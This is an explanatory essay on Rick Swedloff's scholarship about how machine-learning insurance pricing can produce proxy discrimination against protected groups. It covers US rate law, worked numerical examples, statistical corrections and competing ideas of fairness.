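# Rick Swedloff on proxy discrimination, fairness and transparency in algorithmic insurance

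## Swedloff's writings and the law of insurance pricing

Rick Swedloff is a professor at Rutgers Law School who writes about insurance law and the regulation of insurers. Some of his work examines what happens to anti-discrimination law when insurers set prices with machine learning, which uses programs that find patterns in past data to predict losses. He argues that an insurer can remove race or religion from its data, along with the obvious stand-ins for them, and still charge some racial or religious groups more. He concludes that regulators should measure who pays more and then decide whether the difference is acceptable for each type of insurance, such as auto, homeowners, life or health.

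Swedloff earned his law degree from the University of Pennsylvania in 2000, clerked for two federal judges in Delaware and then litigated for four years at the firm Dechert in Philadelphia. According to his Rutgers Law School CV, he came to the school as a visitor in 2008 and became a full professor in 2016. Most of his other articles concern lawyers' malpractice insurance, tort damages and the legal uses of research on happiness.

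Swedloff first set out his view of algorithmic pricing in *Risk Classification's Big Data (R)evolution* (2014), a 35-page symposium article in the Connecticut Insurance Law Journal, and returned to it in *The New Regulatory Imperative for Insurance* (2020), in the Boston College Law Review. The 2020 article also covers robo-advisers, fraud investigations and customized policies, and only about three pages deal with protected groups. He retold its argument for general readers in *Algorithms and AI Are Radically Changing Insurance. Regulators Are Behind the Curve*, a short essay for ProMarket, a blog associated with the University of Chicago's business school.

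The undated CV, whose entries stop at 2020, lists two more papers in progress, "Insurance Without Cause" (with James Davey) and "The Myth of Libertarian Insurance". Neither seems to have been published. The publication list on Swedloff's current Rutgers Law School page ends with the 2020 article, and the recent publications on Davey's University of Bristol page, which run to August 2026, do not include the joint paper.

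The published record is two law review articles, the newer from June 2020, and an essay. In all three, Swedloff argues from legal doctrine and mostly hypothetical examples, and he does not analyze any insurer's prices. He also assumes, explicitly in 2014, that insurers have good data and that the correlations they find reflect real differences in risk. This assumption makes his task harder because he cannot blame unequal prices on bad data.

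### Why insurers price by risk

An insurer selling a year of cover has to estimate how likely a loss is and how large it would be. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss. A driver with a 5% chance of an $8,000 claim has an expected loss of $400, which rises to $1,200 if the chance is 15%. Risk classification means sorting policyholders into groups by expected loss so that the insurer can charge each group a different price. Insurers sort partly by features, such as a driver's age or a home's smoke detectors, and partly by experience, meaning the customer's past claims.

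Suppose an insurer covers a hundred low-risk drivers and a hundred high-risk drivers and charges each of them $800. Ignoring expenses, it breaks even, because each low-risk driver pays $400 more than her expected loss and each high-risk driver pays $400 less. This is called a cross-subsidy, since the extra that lower-risk policyholders pay covers the shortfall from higher-risk ones.

The usual worry about cross-subsidies is adverse selection, in which high-risk people buy insurance while low-risk people stay away. If half of the low-risk drivers find $800 too much and go without, the insurer collects $120,000 and expects to pay out $140,000. It must raise the price to about $933, which may lead more of them to drop out. How often this happens is less clear. Swedloff points to the economist David Hemenway's work on "propitious selection", the opposite pattern, in which cautious people both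 take more care and buy more insurance. The theory of adverse selection also fits drivers poorly, because almost every state requires them to carry liability cover. Mortgage lenders impose a similar requirement on homeowners.

Customers who cannot leave the market can still switch insurers. If a rival learns to tell the two kinds of driver apart and offers the low-risk ones $500, they will switch, and the first insurer will be left with a hundred drivers who each pay $800 and cost $1,200. Each company therefore has a reason to classify at least as finely as its competitors do, even when this brings no new customers into insurance. In the 2014 article, Swedloff calls spending on this kind of classification socially wasteful and warns that fear of being undercut could push insurers into unprofitable investments in data. *Notes on Risk Classification* (2023), a Casualty Actuarial Society working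 paper, makes a similar argument. Age, gender and marital status cost an insurer almost nothing to learn, but the newer factors resemble credit scores, which vendors assemble and sell, and the paper argues that competition will compel insurers to use more of this costly data than is efficient.

Moral hazard is another reason to price by risk. People with insurance may take less care to avoid a loss, and a price that rises with risk gives them an incentive to take more. According to Swedloff, this works only if customers know which factor raised the price and can change it, and if changing it actually makes a loss less likely. A discount for smoke detectors meets these conditions, but a surcharge for being a young man does not, because the customer cannot change that factor.

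Insurers also defend these prices as fair in themselves. Actuarial fairness is the view that a price is fair when it matches the policyholder's expected loss. On this view, the fair prices in the example are $400 and $1,200, and a flat $800 is unfair to the low-risk drivers. Swedloff treats this as one conception of fairness among several, but American rate law comes close to codifying it.

### What "unfairly discriminatory" means

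States are the main regulators of insurance in the United States, an arrangement that Congress confirmed in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. Most states forbid rates that are "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory". A rate is excessive if it brings in more than the insurer needs for expected losses, expenses and a reasonable profit, after counting its investment income. A rate is inadequate if it cannot cover future claims. The concern is that an insurer will undercut its rivals and then be unable to pay its policyholders.

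The remaining term, unfair discrimination, often misleads newcomers. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organization of state insurance regulators, has a model law on property and casualty insurance rates. Under it, unfair discrimination exists when, allowing for practical limitations, "price differentials fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". This test compares prices with costs and does not consider race, religion or sex. An insurer that knowingly charged all two hundred drivers $800 could be in breach although it treated everyone alike, while an insurer that charged $400 and $1,200 would comply even if every driver paying $1,200 belonged to the same ethnic minority. Swedloff writes that the prohibition has "nothing to do with protected minority groups" and concerns cross-subsidies.

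Even specialists have to specify what they mean by "unfairly discriminatory." In *An Actuarial View of Correlation and Causation* (2022), the American Academy of Actuaries reports public concern that complex models could create "unfairly discriminatory" results for people in protected classes, and also defines the phrase in its rate-regulation sense.

The rule's history helps explain its narrowness. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, regional groups of fire insurers shared claims data and suggested rates to their members, and legislators feared that they would act as a cartel. States built rate regulation to deal with monopoly pricing and insolvency. Swedloff, following the insurance-law scholar Daniel Schwarcz, doubts that the part about excessive and discriminatory rates is still clearly justified where insurers compete on price. But insurers can now use AI to estimate how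 likely customers are to shop around and charge the loyal ones more, so that two people with the same expected loss pay different prices, and Swedloff thinks this part of the rule does cover that practice. If a price tracks expected loss, however, regulators cannot object to it under the rate standard, whichever group ends up paying.

### State bans on named traits

Groups are protected only where a separate law names a trait, such as race, religion or national origin, and forbids insurers to use it in pricing. Such a trait is called a protected characteristic. New York, for example, bars insurers from using race, color, creed, national origin or disability.

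Swedloff calls these laws "fairly weak", first because they are patchy. By his account in 2020, some states, but not all, prohibit the use of race, religion and national origin in consumer lines. Some also bar the use of gender, sexual orientation or age in particular lines. Some keep health insurers from using genetic information, and far fewer extend that ban to life and disability insurance. Federal law adds limits in health and homeowners insurance but very few elsewhere. In a footnote to the 2014 article, he wrote that states had, for the most part, not prohibited even explicit discrimination by race, religion or national origin.

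Swedloff's account of state law relies on a survey by Ronen Avraham, Kyle Logue and Daniel Schwarcz of the relevant laws in all fifty states and the District of Columbia. In *Towards a Universal Framework for Insurance Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2014), they argue that the variation is less arbitrary than it looks. They find that much of it follows from how well a trait predicts losses, how much adverse selection a ban would cause, and how far people regard discrimination on that trait as illicit. If they are right, some of the gaps are deliberate, and a regulator who wants to close them would have to revisit a policy choice. Swedloff accepts that the inconsistencies may reflect reasoned judgment as well as lobbying, and he traces the weakness of the laws partly to the lack of an agreed idea of a fair price. The survey is more than a decade old, so the number of states with a given rule may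 well have changed.

The bans are also weak. They typically stop an insurer from using the trait as an independent variable, meaning a direct input to the price, and many go no further. They may not cover a proxy, which is a permitted variable or combination of variables that stands in for a protected characteristic. Swedloff's standard example is zip code, which in a segregated city is a good indicator of race.

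Proxy discrimination and disparate impact are easily confused. Proxy discrimination is the use of a neutral variable whose predictive value comes at least partly from its link to a protected characteristic. Disparate impact is a heavier burden on a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, whatever the cause or intent. Suppose that zip code predicts theft claims only because thieves are active in certain streets. If most residents there belong to a racial minority, higher premiums have a disparate impact on that minority, but zip code is not a stand-in for race. If some of zip code's predictive value comes from its link to race, the insurer is also engaging in proxy discrimination. The typical state ban does not address proxy discrimination or disparate impact.

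This fits poorly with how Swedloff frames his argument elsewhere. In the introduction to the 2020 article, he writes that in the "old world" a ban on certain features and their obvious proxies prevented invidious discrimination, and that this approach fails only with AI. A few pages later he concedes that the laws often don't restrict obvious proxies. In the ProMarket essay he writes only that the old approach "seemingly" prevented discrimination, which is easier to defend. The old protections had large gaps before any insurer adopted machine learning, and the case for reform does not require that they once worked.

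### From chosen variables to a search for correlations

In Swedloff's account, machine learning changes who or what selects the variables. In older statistical pricing, people select them. An underwriter of homeowners insurance starts with a list of factors that plausibly matter, such as the age of the house, its materials, the distance to a fire station and whether the residents smoke. The insurer compares those factors with past claims and sets its prices accordingly. Anyone checking the result for forbidden traits or obvious proxies has a fairly short list to read.

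With machine learning, the insurer can start from a large amount of data that nobody has picked for relevance, including tweets, Facebook likes, Google searches and online purchases. The program scores policyholders, compares the scores with the losses that occurred, adjusts the weight on each factor and repeats these steps until the predictions stop improving. Swedloff calls this "somewhat unsupervised". He means only that no person decides beforehand which variables count. Computer scientists would normally call it supervised learning, because the past losses supply the right answers. People still choose the data and the quantity to predict.

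The new method also makes prices harder to explain. A causal story explains why a trait makes a loss more likely, rather than just showing that the two are correlated. Insurers can easily tell one about smoking and early death. Swedloff argues that with hundreds or thousands of inputs, any such story is at best a rationalization after the fact. This is a problem for regulators who ask for one, as New York's did in a 2019 letter to life insurers.

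The contrast is one of degree, as he says in places. He writes in the 2014 article that all risk classification rests on correlation, and his example of a puzzling variable is the credit score, which auto insurers adopted well before the techniques he worries about. A credit score has no obvious connection with car accidents, though some researchers have suggested that financial risk-taking and risky driving share psychological and biological roots. He grants in 2020 that impenetrable proxies could arise under traditional statistics too, and bases his claim on the much larger number of variables.

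Swedloff's leading real-world example is weaker than his hypothetical ones. The ProMarket essay opens with the life insurer John Hancock, which, by his account, stopped pricing policies by traditional demographics in September 2018 and turned to data from wearable devices, phone apps and websites. But he says the company rewards exercise and healthy eating, whose link to a longer life is easy to understand, so it is using new data for a familiar purpose. The harder case is a model that raises a price because of a mixture of shopping habits and phone records that no underwriter would have thought to try, and that happens to pick out members of a protected group.

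## How a pricing model can rediscover a protected characteristic

In the 2020 article, Swedloff presents the problem as a series of bans, each of which leaves a way around it. Suppose members of a protected group cost an insurer more on average, and the state bans the group trait from pricing. The model may then put weight on an obvious stand-in such as zip code, so the state bans that too. Next, the model may pick up a stand-in that nobody recognizes, including a regulator who reads the list of inputs. In the last case, which Swedloff thinks more likely, several variables that are not proxies individually track the group together in ways that "could be impenetrable", and the group pays more although the insurer has obeyed every ban.

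In the 2014 version, Swedloff starts instead from a worry about "unexpected correlations" between behavior and losses, and the burden on a group is a by-product. For example, Jews may search online for the time of sundown more often than other people do, and an insurer may find that such searches predict Tay-Sachs disease. An observer could easily see the link to a group in some of his examples, such as people of Filipino descent following the boxer Manny Pacquiao on Twitter, but could infer nothing from others, such as buying a certain kind of paper towel.

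The later version is the stronger argument because it explains why such correlations would turn up. The banned trait helped predict losses, and other variables carry some of the same information. This explanation works only if the groups differ in average loss. Otherwise, a variable that reflects only group membership does not help predict losses and has no weight in a well-fitted model.

### A worked example

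In an invented example, two groups of equal size have expected losses of $1,200 and $800 per person. The law forbids the insurer to use group membership, but the insurer knows who has a certain shopping habit, which is shared by 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Within either group, people with the habit cost no more than people without it.

Across all customers, though, the habit predicts losses. Four in five people who have it belong to the costlier group, so their average expected loss is 0.8 × $1,200 + 0.2 × $800 = $1,120. For people without the habit, it is $880. If the insurer charges those two prices, members of the costlier group pay $1,072 on average and members of the cheaper group pay $928. That gap of $144 is 36% of the $400 gap that would result if the insurer used the trait openly. A member of the cheaper group who has the habit pays $320 more than her expected loss.

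The size of the gap depends heavily on how closely the habit tracks the group. If 95% of the first group and 5% of the second have it, the prices are $1,180 and $820, and the gap is $324. At 60% and 40% it is only $16. (With equal groups and shares that mirror each other like this, the gap is $400 times the square of the difference between the shares.)

A single weak signal therefore has little effect, which is why Swedloff's last step matters. Suppose the insurer has data on 25 habits, each found in 60% of one group and 40% of the other, and that the habits are independent within each group. A model that combines them optimally produces a gap of about $223, and removing any one habit hardly changes it. Real habits overlap, so 25 of them would usually reveal less.

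### Why a model finds substitutes

Anya Prince, a law professor at the University of Iowa, and Daniel Schwarcz give the fullest account of the mechanism in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). They treat proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact in which a variable is useful to the insurer partly because it burdens a protected group.

Their main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Members are relatively likely to have a family history of these cancers. If the model also had data on everyone's genetic predisposition, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if African Americans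 bear most of the extra cost, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that controlled for race.

Prince and Schwarcz state that this last point assumes factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial difference in life expectancy. Prince's slide presentation *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives an example in which Facebook likes stand in for race, and race predicts mortality. The two examples are compatible if the second model has no data on income or healthcare, because whether a variable counts as a proxy depends partly on what other variables the model includes.

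A pricing model can rediscover a protected characteristic without anyone intending it. Redlining, in which banks and insurers refused to serve mostly Black neighborhoods, was deliberate, but an insurer that only wants accurate predictions may not know that its variables are proxies for a protected characteristic.

Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three kinds of proxy discrimination by asking why the banned trait predicts losses:

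- **Causal:** the trait itself produces the loss. The gene for Huntington's disease is their clearest case. A model without genetic test results could use family history or visits to a support group's website.
- **Opaque:** the trait tracks a cause that nobody can yet identify or measure well. Sex predicts auto claims partly because girls tend to drive more carefully than boys, and care is hard to measure. Devices that record sudden stops may eventually make sex redundant.
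- **Indirect:** the trait tracks something measurable that happens to be missing from the data. If a job requires height and the employer has no data on it, a model may use Netflix viewing to infer sex, because sex predicts height. Adding height can end this.

They call the trait "directly predictive" in the causal and opaque cases, and argue that proxy discrimination by AI is then "virtually inevitable". Training takes no account of why a variable improves the predictions. If a banned trait holds information that no permitted variable captures more directly, anything correlated with the trait can improve the predictions a little. If a regulator removes the best substitute, the model gives more weight to the next best. Extra data improves the reconstruction of the trait, much as the move from 80% to 95% did in the example.

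The mechanism is sound, but it predicts only the direction of the effect, not its size. A gap of $16 would fit the argument as well as one of $324. Prince and Schwarcz also concede that the kinds of proxy discrimination mix in practice. Sex predicts life expectancy partly through hormones, partly through social factors that are hard to measure, and partly through habits such as smoking. They say it is "immensely difficult, if not impossible" to work out in advance how likely a given model is to proxy discriminate.

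### Taking the proxy effect out

Statisticians can remove a proxy effect if they have data on the trait. Prince and Schwarcz take this method from a 2011 economics paper by Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor. Swedloff cited the same paper in a 2014 footnote about credit scores, but he does not return to it in his 2020 discussion of protected groups.

The first step is to include the banned trait in the model. In the shopping example, a model that includes both group membership and the habit attributes the whole $400 difference to membership and none of it to the habit. The second step is to price everyone as if they had the population average of the trait, which here is an even split between the two groups. Everyone's price is then 0.5 × $1,200 + 0.5 × $800 = $1,000, whether or not they have the habit.

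Actuaries have a matching formula, which Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, introduced. Write x for a customer's permitted characteristics, d for the protected one, and μ(x, d) for the expected loss given both. An insurer that simply leaves d out ends up charging

price(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x), summed over the values of d.

The weights P(d | x) are the probabilities of belonging to each group given the permitted data. The model never receives the trait, but its prices behave as if it had guessed it. For someone with the shopping habit, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The discrimination-free price replaces them with weights that are the same for every customer:

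price*(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P*(d).

In the example, these are 0.5 and 0.5. According to *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), the natural choice for P* is the trait's overall distribution, though an insurer may choose other weights, for instance so that total premiums still match total expected claims.

*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes extending the method to several protected traits at once, and *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) extends it to traits that the insurer has only in privacy-protected form. The need for trait data is a serious obstacle, since Prince and Schwarcz report that most states bar insurers from collecting information on characteristics such as race or income. They add that an insurer that learns how well a banned trait predicts losses might be tempted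 to use it deliberately, that a mandatory correction could face a constitutional challenge, and that regulators may lack the skills to check the correction.

The correction also makes each member of the cheaper group pay a $200 cross-subsidy. An insurer would find it hard to make the correction alone, because a rival that still priced on the shopping habit could offer people without that habit a premium of $880.

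Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, prove a general version of this trade-off. For every customer's premium to match their individual risk, the price classes must differ in their group make-up by at least a certain amount. In the shopping example, the only fully accurate price classes are the two groups themselves.

### When the signal itself causes losses

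Suppose the habit is late-night driving instead of shopping, and that it does cause accidents. As before, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second have the habit. In both groups, people who drive late have an expected loss of $1,120, and everyone else has an expected loss of $880.

The insurer charges the same two prices as before, and the gap between the groups is again $144. But this time, correcting the prices by averaging out group membership changes none of them, because membership adds no information once the model includes late-night driving. The result is disparate impact without proxy discrimination. Distinguishing this case from the shopping case requires comparing losses within each group, not just looking at the prices and what each group pays.

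A variable can also predict losses in its own right while acting as a proxy for group membership. Suppose late-night driving adds $240 to a person's expected loss in either group, while the groups' average losses are again $1,200 and $800. In the first group, expected losses are then $1,248 for late-night drivers and $1,008 for the rest. In the second, they are $992 and $752. An insurer that ignores group membership charges late-night drivers about $1,197 and everyone else about $803, a surcharge of $394. Only $240 of this reflects the driving, and the other $154 reflects group membership.

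| What the signal does | Prices with and without it | Gap between groups | Corrected prices | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only tracks the group | $1,120 and $880 | $144 | $1,000 and $1,000 | $0 |
| Only causes losses | $1,120 and $880 | $144 | $1,120 and $880 | $144 |
| Does both | $1,197 and $803 | $236 | $1,120 and $880 | $144 |

Actuarial researchers have encountered the same distinction. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, found that the natural price in their example failed all three of the most popular tests of fairness between groups, a result they called puzzling. The driving case suggests that this can happen because such tests compare outcomes between groups and don't detect whether a variable is standing in for the trait.

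Swedloff does not sharply separate the two cases. Soon after describing hidden proxies, he discusses an insurer that bases homeowners premiums on local crime rates, which may correlate with race. The statistical correction would remove a price difference due to a pure stand-in, but much of this one would probably remain because thefts cause claims. Swedloff needs the distinction less than Prince and Schwarcz do, because he wants regulators to look at who pays more, whatever the mechanism. But it could matter to a regulator who relied on the correction to deal with his crime example.

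### Other remedies

Prince and Schwarcz reject two familiar remedies: bans on obvious proxies and disparate impact liability. The federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which covers health insurers and employers, bans obvious proxies by defining genetic information to include family history and visits to a genetic counselor. But a model could still use membership in a genetics page on social media. Even where the law provides for disparate impact liability, a firm can defend a practice as a business necessity, and a proxy that predicts claims serves an obvious business purpose.

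Besides the statistical correction, Prince and Schwarcz see promise in four approaches. The most drastic allows insurers to use only approved variables. Under the Affordable Care Act, health insurers may vary premiums only by the number of people covered, location, age and smoking. California's Proposition 103 limits auto insurers to driving record, mileage, years of experience and any factors the state's insurance commissioner adds. Prince and Schwarcz consider this approach one of the most effective and perhaps the least likely to work, because it changes so much. They also note that health insurers have found other ways to avoid costly customers, such as designing benefits that do not appeal to them.

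A second approach is to give the model more data. This can end indirect proxy discrimination, as adding height does in the hiring example, but it also supplies better proxies for traits that are directly predictive and reduces people's privacy. A third is to publish results by group, as a federal law requires of mortgage lenders. These figures show only disparate impact, though a large disparity is a warning sign of proxy discrimination when the banned trait is known to predict losses well.

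The last approach requires a plausible causal explanation for the variables in a model, or at least for those with the most weight, since some models use 70,000 variables. If a life insurer analyzes applicants' photographs, baggy eyes might pass as a sign of poor sleep, but a hairstyle would not. Prince and Schwarcz argue that a variable with a causal link to the outcome cannot be acting as a proxy. That claim is too strong, as the third row of the table shows, because late-night driving has a plausible causal explanation and $154 of the surcharge still comes from group membership. A regulator can use a causal test to weed out variables that have no causal role of their own, but not to judge whether a surcharge is the right size.

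### How large the effect is

Critics have long argued that credit-based insurance scores act as proxies for race and income. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, tested this for auto insurance. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes this test as a check for omitted-variable bias, which arises when a model leaves out a relevant variable and a correlated one absorbs its effect. The analyst estimates claims costs from the score and other permitted variables, then adds race, ethnicity and neighborhood income. If the score's weight shrinks, the reduction is the proxy effect. In the mixed driving case, the surcharge would fall from $394 to $240. Colorado's insurance regulator used the same idea in a 2023 draft regulation. A weaker test measures only how well the permitted variables predict the protected trait, which shows that proxy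 discrimination is possible but not how large it is.

The evidence on credit scores does not point to a large proxy effect. Prince and Schwarcz, who cite the FTC's report, call the accusation plausible on its face but not empirically supported. They say much of the evidence suggests the scores predict claims because they measure how careful people are. They also cite a 2017 study by Darcy Steeg Morris, Schwarcz and Joshua Teitelbaum, which found that one insurer's scores did not act as a proxy for income. Yet they think using credit information almost certainly burdens low-income and minority policyholders more than others. If they are right on both counts, credit scores are more like late-night driving than the shopping habit.

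These studies concern a single score, so they provide little evidence about Swedloff's last step, in which hundreds of weak signals combine. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) describes a newer analysis of a motor insurance portfolio, in which Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich did find a proxy effect. Under standard pricing models, young members of one ethnic minority would pay more than they would if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on prices. An average over the whole minority could understate or miss such an effect.

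## Actuarial fairness against anti-discrimination norms

Swedloff describes two ideas of fairness for judging a measured price gap between two groups, and he does not adopt either outright. The first is actuarial fairness, which he calls "a sort of libertarian pricing". Under the second, it also matters where the risk came from, including whether the customer deserves it or can control it and whether it results from past injustice.

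### The case for pricing by risk alone

Low-risk buyers have a strong complaint against cross-subsidies. Suppose that 30 of an insurer's 100 homeowners live where burglary is common and have an expected theft loss of $500 a year, while the other 70 have an expected loss of $100. If everyone pays the same price for theft cover, the insurer must charge $220 to cover its expected losses. Each low-risk homeowner then pays $120 more than her own risk costs, and each high-risk homeowner pays $280 less. If 60 of the 100 were high-risk, each low-risk homeowner would pay $240 more than her own risk costs.

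The people paying this extra charge did not cause the burglaries. Some of them may also be poorer than the people they subsidize, since the subsidy follows risk and not income. In a footnote, Swedloff mentions a real dispute of this kind, in which the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2016 that subsidized flood insurance benefits the rich more than the poor. He accepts the concern but answers that society may value beachfront homes, reasoning that would seem to justify almost any subsidy.

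A flat price can also drive low-risk buyers away. Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz give the example of Harvard University, which offered its employees a generous health plan and a less generous one. The riskier employees chose the generous plan, and a "death spiral" followed, in which higher costs push out healthier members, which raises costs again. They also cite research by Peter Siegelman showing that such spirals are quite rare. The complaint about the extra $120 does not depend on them and is, if anything, stronger where the law or a mortgage lender requires people to have cover.

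### The case for asking where the risk came from

Women who have suffered domestic abuse need more health care over their lives than other women, so an insurer that charges them more is not mistaken about their risk. But as Swedloff notes, following the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, these women do not deserve the extra cost and cannot change the history that raised it. The economist Alexander Tabarrok made a similar point about Huntington's disease. Charging people with the gene a higher premium will not reduce how many people have it, so it only transfers wealth from them to everyone else.

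Race adds a further reason, because if a group has higher losses as a result of how society treated it in the past, risk-based prices add to that harm. The insurance-law scholar Tom Baker, whom Swedloff quotes in the 2014 article, says that risk classification "saddles people with all the consequences of their high risk status". It also lets low-risk people keep all the benefits of their status, whether or not they deserve them. This is probably the best answer to the low-risk homeowners, whose $100 price may owe as much to luck as the $500 price does.

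High premiums can also keep people from driving or owning a home, and they may harm others too, since the victims of an uninsured driver may have nobody to collect from. Many states therefore set up residual pools, in which private insurers share responsibility for customers considered too risky for the ordinary market.

The second idea of fairness is difficult to apply because someone has to judge what people deserve and what they control. In the 2014 article, Swedloff notes that fit people fall ill and some smokers never get cancer, but he does not settle what it means to control one's health. A regulator who relied on this idea of fairness would find that question harder to avoid.

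### Three test cases

In the 2020 article, Swedloff works through three examples in which members of one group cost insurers more.

Swedloff finds it defensible to charge older people more for life insurance, although nobody can control their age. One reason is that older people are more likely to die in the coming year, and the causal explanation is strong. His other reason is that younger people use life insurance to protect their families against the loss of their earnings, while older people have had more time to save and may have less income to replace. He could have added that most people who pay the higher price were once young enough to pay the lower one. People do not move between races in this way, so his conclusion about age is a poor guide to whether insurers may price by race.

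His second example is homeowners insurance in high-crime areas, where more residents belong to a protected group. He says there are strong arguments on both sides. Charging more in these areas spares people in safer areas from paying a subsidy, may limit adverse selection and may encourage efforts such as community policing. But the crime may have historical and social causes, and residents may be unable to afford to move. Insurance also matters a lot to homeowners because it secures the mortgage and so lowers the interest rate. Swedloff does not reach a verdict, but he says the higher rates "look more problematic" than those in the life insurance case and that a cross-subsidy is easier to justify.

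The point about community policing is weak. Pricing by an area's crime rate gives a single household little reason to act, because the household can do little to change that rate. In the 2014 article, Swedloff wrote that people who cannot move probably cannot reduce the risk.

The third example is health insurance for women in their twenties and thirties. Without the Affordable Care Act, which bars health insurers from pricing by sex, these women's premiums might rise sharply because pregnancy and childbirth are expensive. Swedloff considers it unreasonable to charge women this whole cost, because men are also involved in having children and society values children highly.

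The causal link to insurance costs is strong in all three cases. Age makes death more likely, theft leads to claims, and pregnancy leads to medical bills. The strength of that link therefore cannot explain why Swedloff treats the cases differently. His answers seem to depend more on who is responsible for the cost and how much harm a high price does.

### Disparate impact as a starting point

Swedloff concludes that regulators should focus on the disparate impact of neutral rates rather than intentional discrimination. A regulator who looks for intent will find none if an insurer's model picks out a protected group by accident.

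Swedloff does not want regulators to ban every rate that has a disparate impact. Some groups will always pay more than others, so a general ban would eliminate most risk pricing. He thinks whether an impact matters depends on the line of insurance, its social importance and the potential causal story.

The 2014 article was closer to all-or-nothing. If a state viewed a line of insurance mainly as a way to spread risk and chose to protect vulnerable groups, it should forbid any extra burden on them. A state that did not view the line this way "need not worry". The 2020 version gives regulators less guidance but more discretion to allow one price gap and forbid another within the same line.

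### Hidden prices and stigma

Openly charging a group more for insurance can stigmatize its members as well as raise their costs. In the 2014 article, Swedloff worries that if an insurer charges Jews more because of Tay-Sachs disease, others may come to believe that Jews deserve the disease or are a burden on society. A surcharge based on a history of domestic abuse could suggest that victims are to blame for their medical costs.

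Swedloff argues that these harms mostly disappear when the model is opaque. If nobody, including the insurer, knows that most of the customers paying more belong to one group, it is hard to see how the prices could reinforce a stereotype or insult anyone, although the group still pays more.

Opacity also removes the moral hazard argument for risk pricing, which depends on customers knowing why their premium rose. The remaining dispute is between people who don't want low-risk buyers to subsidize others, or who fear those buyers will leave, and people who object to the burden that risk pricing puts on the group. They disagree about what insurance is for, which the dispute over stigma had obscured.

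This argument works only while the group effect stays secret. Swedloff proposed in 2020 that regulators make data on prices and race public. People would then learn that a group pays more without learning why, and some of the stigma might return. He does not discuss this drawback. Publishing the data may well be worthwhile anyway, because regulators cannot correct a burden they do not know about.

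### Whether two regulators would agree

Swedloff gives no weights or thresholds for his three considerations, so two regulators could reach opposite decisions and both say they had followed him. Suppose they review the burglary prices of $500 and $100. One orders a flat price because lenders require the cover, home ownership is important and segregation helped to concentrate crime in certain areas. The other approves the insurer's prices because theft directly causes claims and a flat price would cost each low-risk homeowner $120.

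Two of the three considerations on Swedloff's list overlap, because the social importance of a line of insurance is a fact about the line. The list also omits adverse selection and whether people deserve their risk, though both affect his discussion of the test cases. He acknowledges that regulators have no easy rules of thumb here.

There is some evidence that such judgments follow a pattern. The three factors that Avraham and colleagues use to explain differences in state law each affect legislation in their own way:

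- **Predictive power:** legislatures are more likely to address a trait at all, whether to permit or prohibit its use, if it helps predict losses.
- **Adverse selection:** they tend to permit its use if a ban could plausibly cause substantial adverse selection.
- **Social suspicion:** they are more inclined to prohibit its use if this would combat, or appear to combat, illicit discrimination.

Sexual orientation shows how these factors work. States tend not to regulate its use in auto insurance because it doesn't help insurers predict driving risk. In health insurance, the expected cost differences are relatively small, so a ban would probably not cause much adverse selection. Such discrimination had also been becoming less socially acceptable. The authors suggest that a state regulator could therefore treat the practice as unfair discrimination, as Colorado had already done.

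Avraham and colleagues' model improves on Swedloff's list in one respect. A regulator can estimate how well a variable predicts losses and how many customers would leave after a ban, while the "social importance" of a line of insurance is much harder to measure. But their model also leaves the balancing to judgment. It deliberately excludes differences between states, such as the strength of the insurance lobby, so it gives no reason to expect regulators in two states to agree. It also explains only laws about the open use of named traits, and a ban on pricing by race does not settle whether insurers may use crime rates, which can act as a proxy for race.

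### The objection that risk-based prices should stand

Insurers can object that they apply the same standard to everyone if every price matches the customer's expected loss. A group's higher average premium then reflects its losses, which the insurer did not cause. If a regulator imposes a flat price in the burglary example, the burglaries continue and other people pay for them. An insurer that expects to lose $280 on each high-risk customer also has a reason to sell fewer policies in that area.

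Some courts and commentators read "unfair discrimination" in a way that supports this view. Avraham and colleagues cite a 1983 Florida decision for the position that discrimination is unfair only if actuarial data cannot justify it. Some federal officials now object to disparate-impact liability altogether. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) argues in an August notice that such liability pushes the organizations it funds towards "racial balancing", treating racial groups differently to even out the results.

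However, states already override accurate prices. A ban on pricing by race applies even if race predicts losses, and residual pools make insurers accept customers they would rather refuse. Those who favor a broader reading of "unfair discrimination" point out that the narrow one could justify charging African Americans more for life insurance. Anyone who rejects that result accepts that an accurate prediction is sometimes not enough to justify a price. Insurers also ignore some accurate predictors voluntarily. According to Avraham and colleagues, auto and life insurers often disregarded occupation, although it predicts claims and is easy to learn. Fear of a public or regulatory backlash seems to be part of the reason.

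HUD's argument is weaker against a rule that removes a variable for every customer. An insurer can stop using crime rates without knowing anyone's race or charging two people with the same risk different prices because of race. But the regulator would still have chosen to remove that variable because of its racial effect, so the constitutional objection might remain.

The reply is less successful on who should pay. Even if residents of high-crime areas should not bear the whole cost of burglary, it does not follow that other homeowners with the same insurer should bear the rest. In the 2014 article, Swedloff raises this problem about obstetricians, whose malpractice premiums may drive them into other fields. He asks whether other doctors should subsidize them through higher premiums or the public should do so through taxes, and leaves the question open. The same choice exists for homeowners,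 and a tax-funded subsidy could take account of income.

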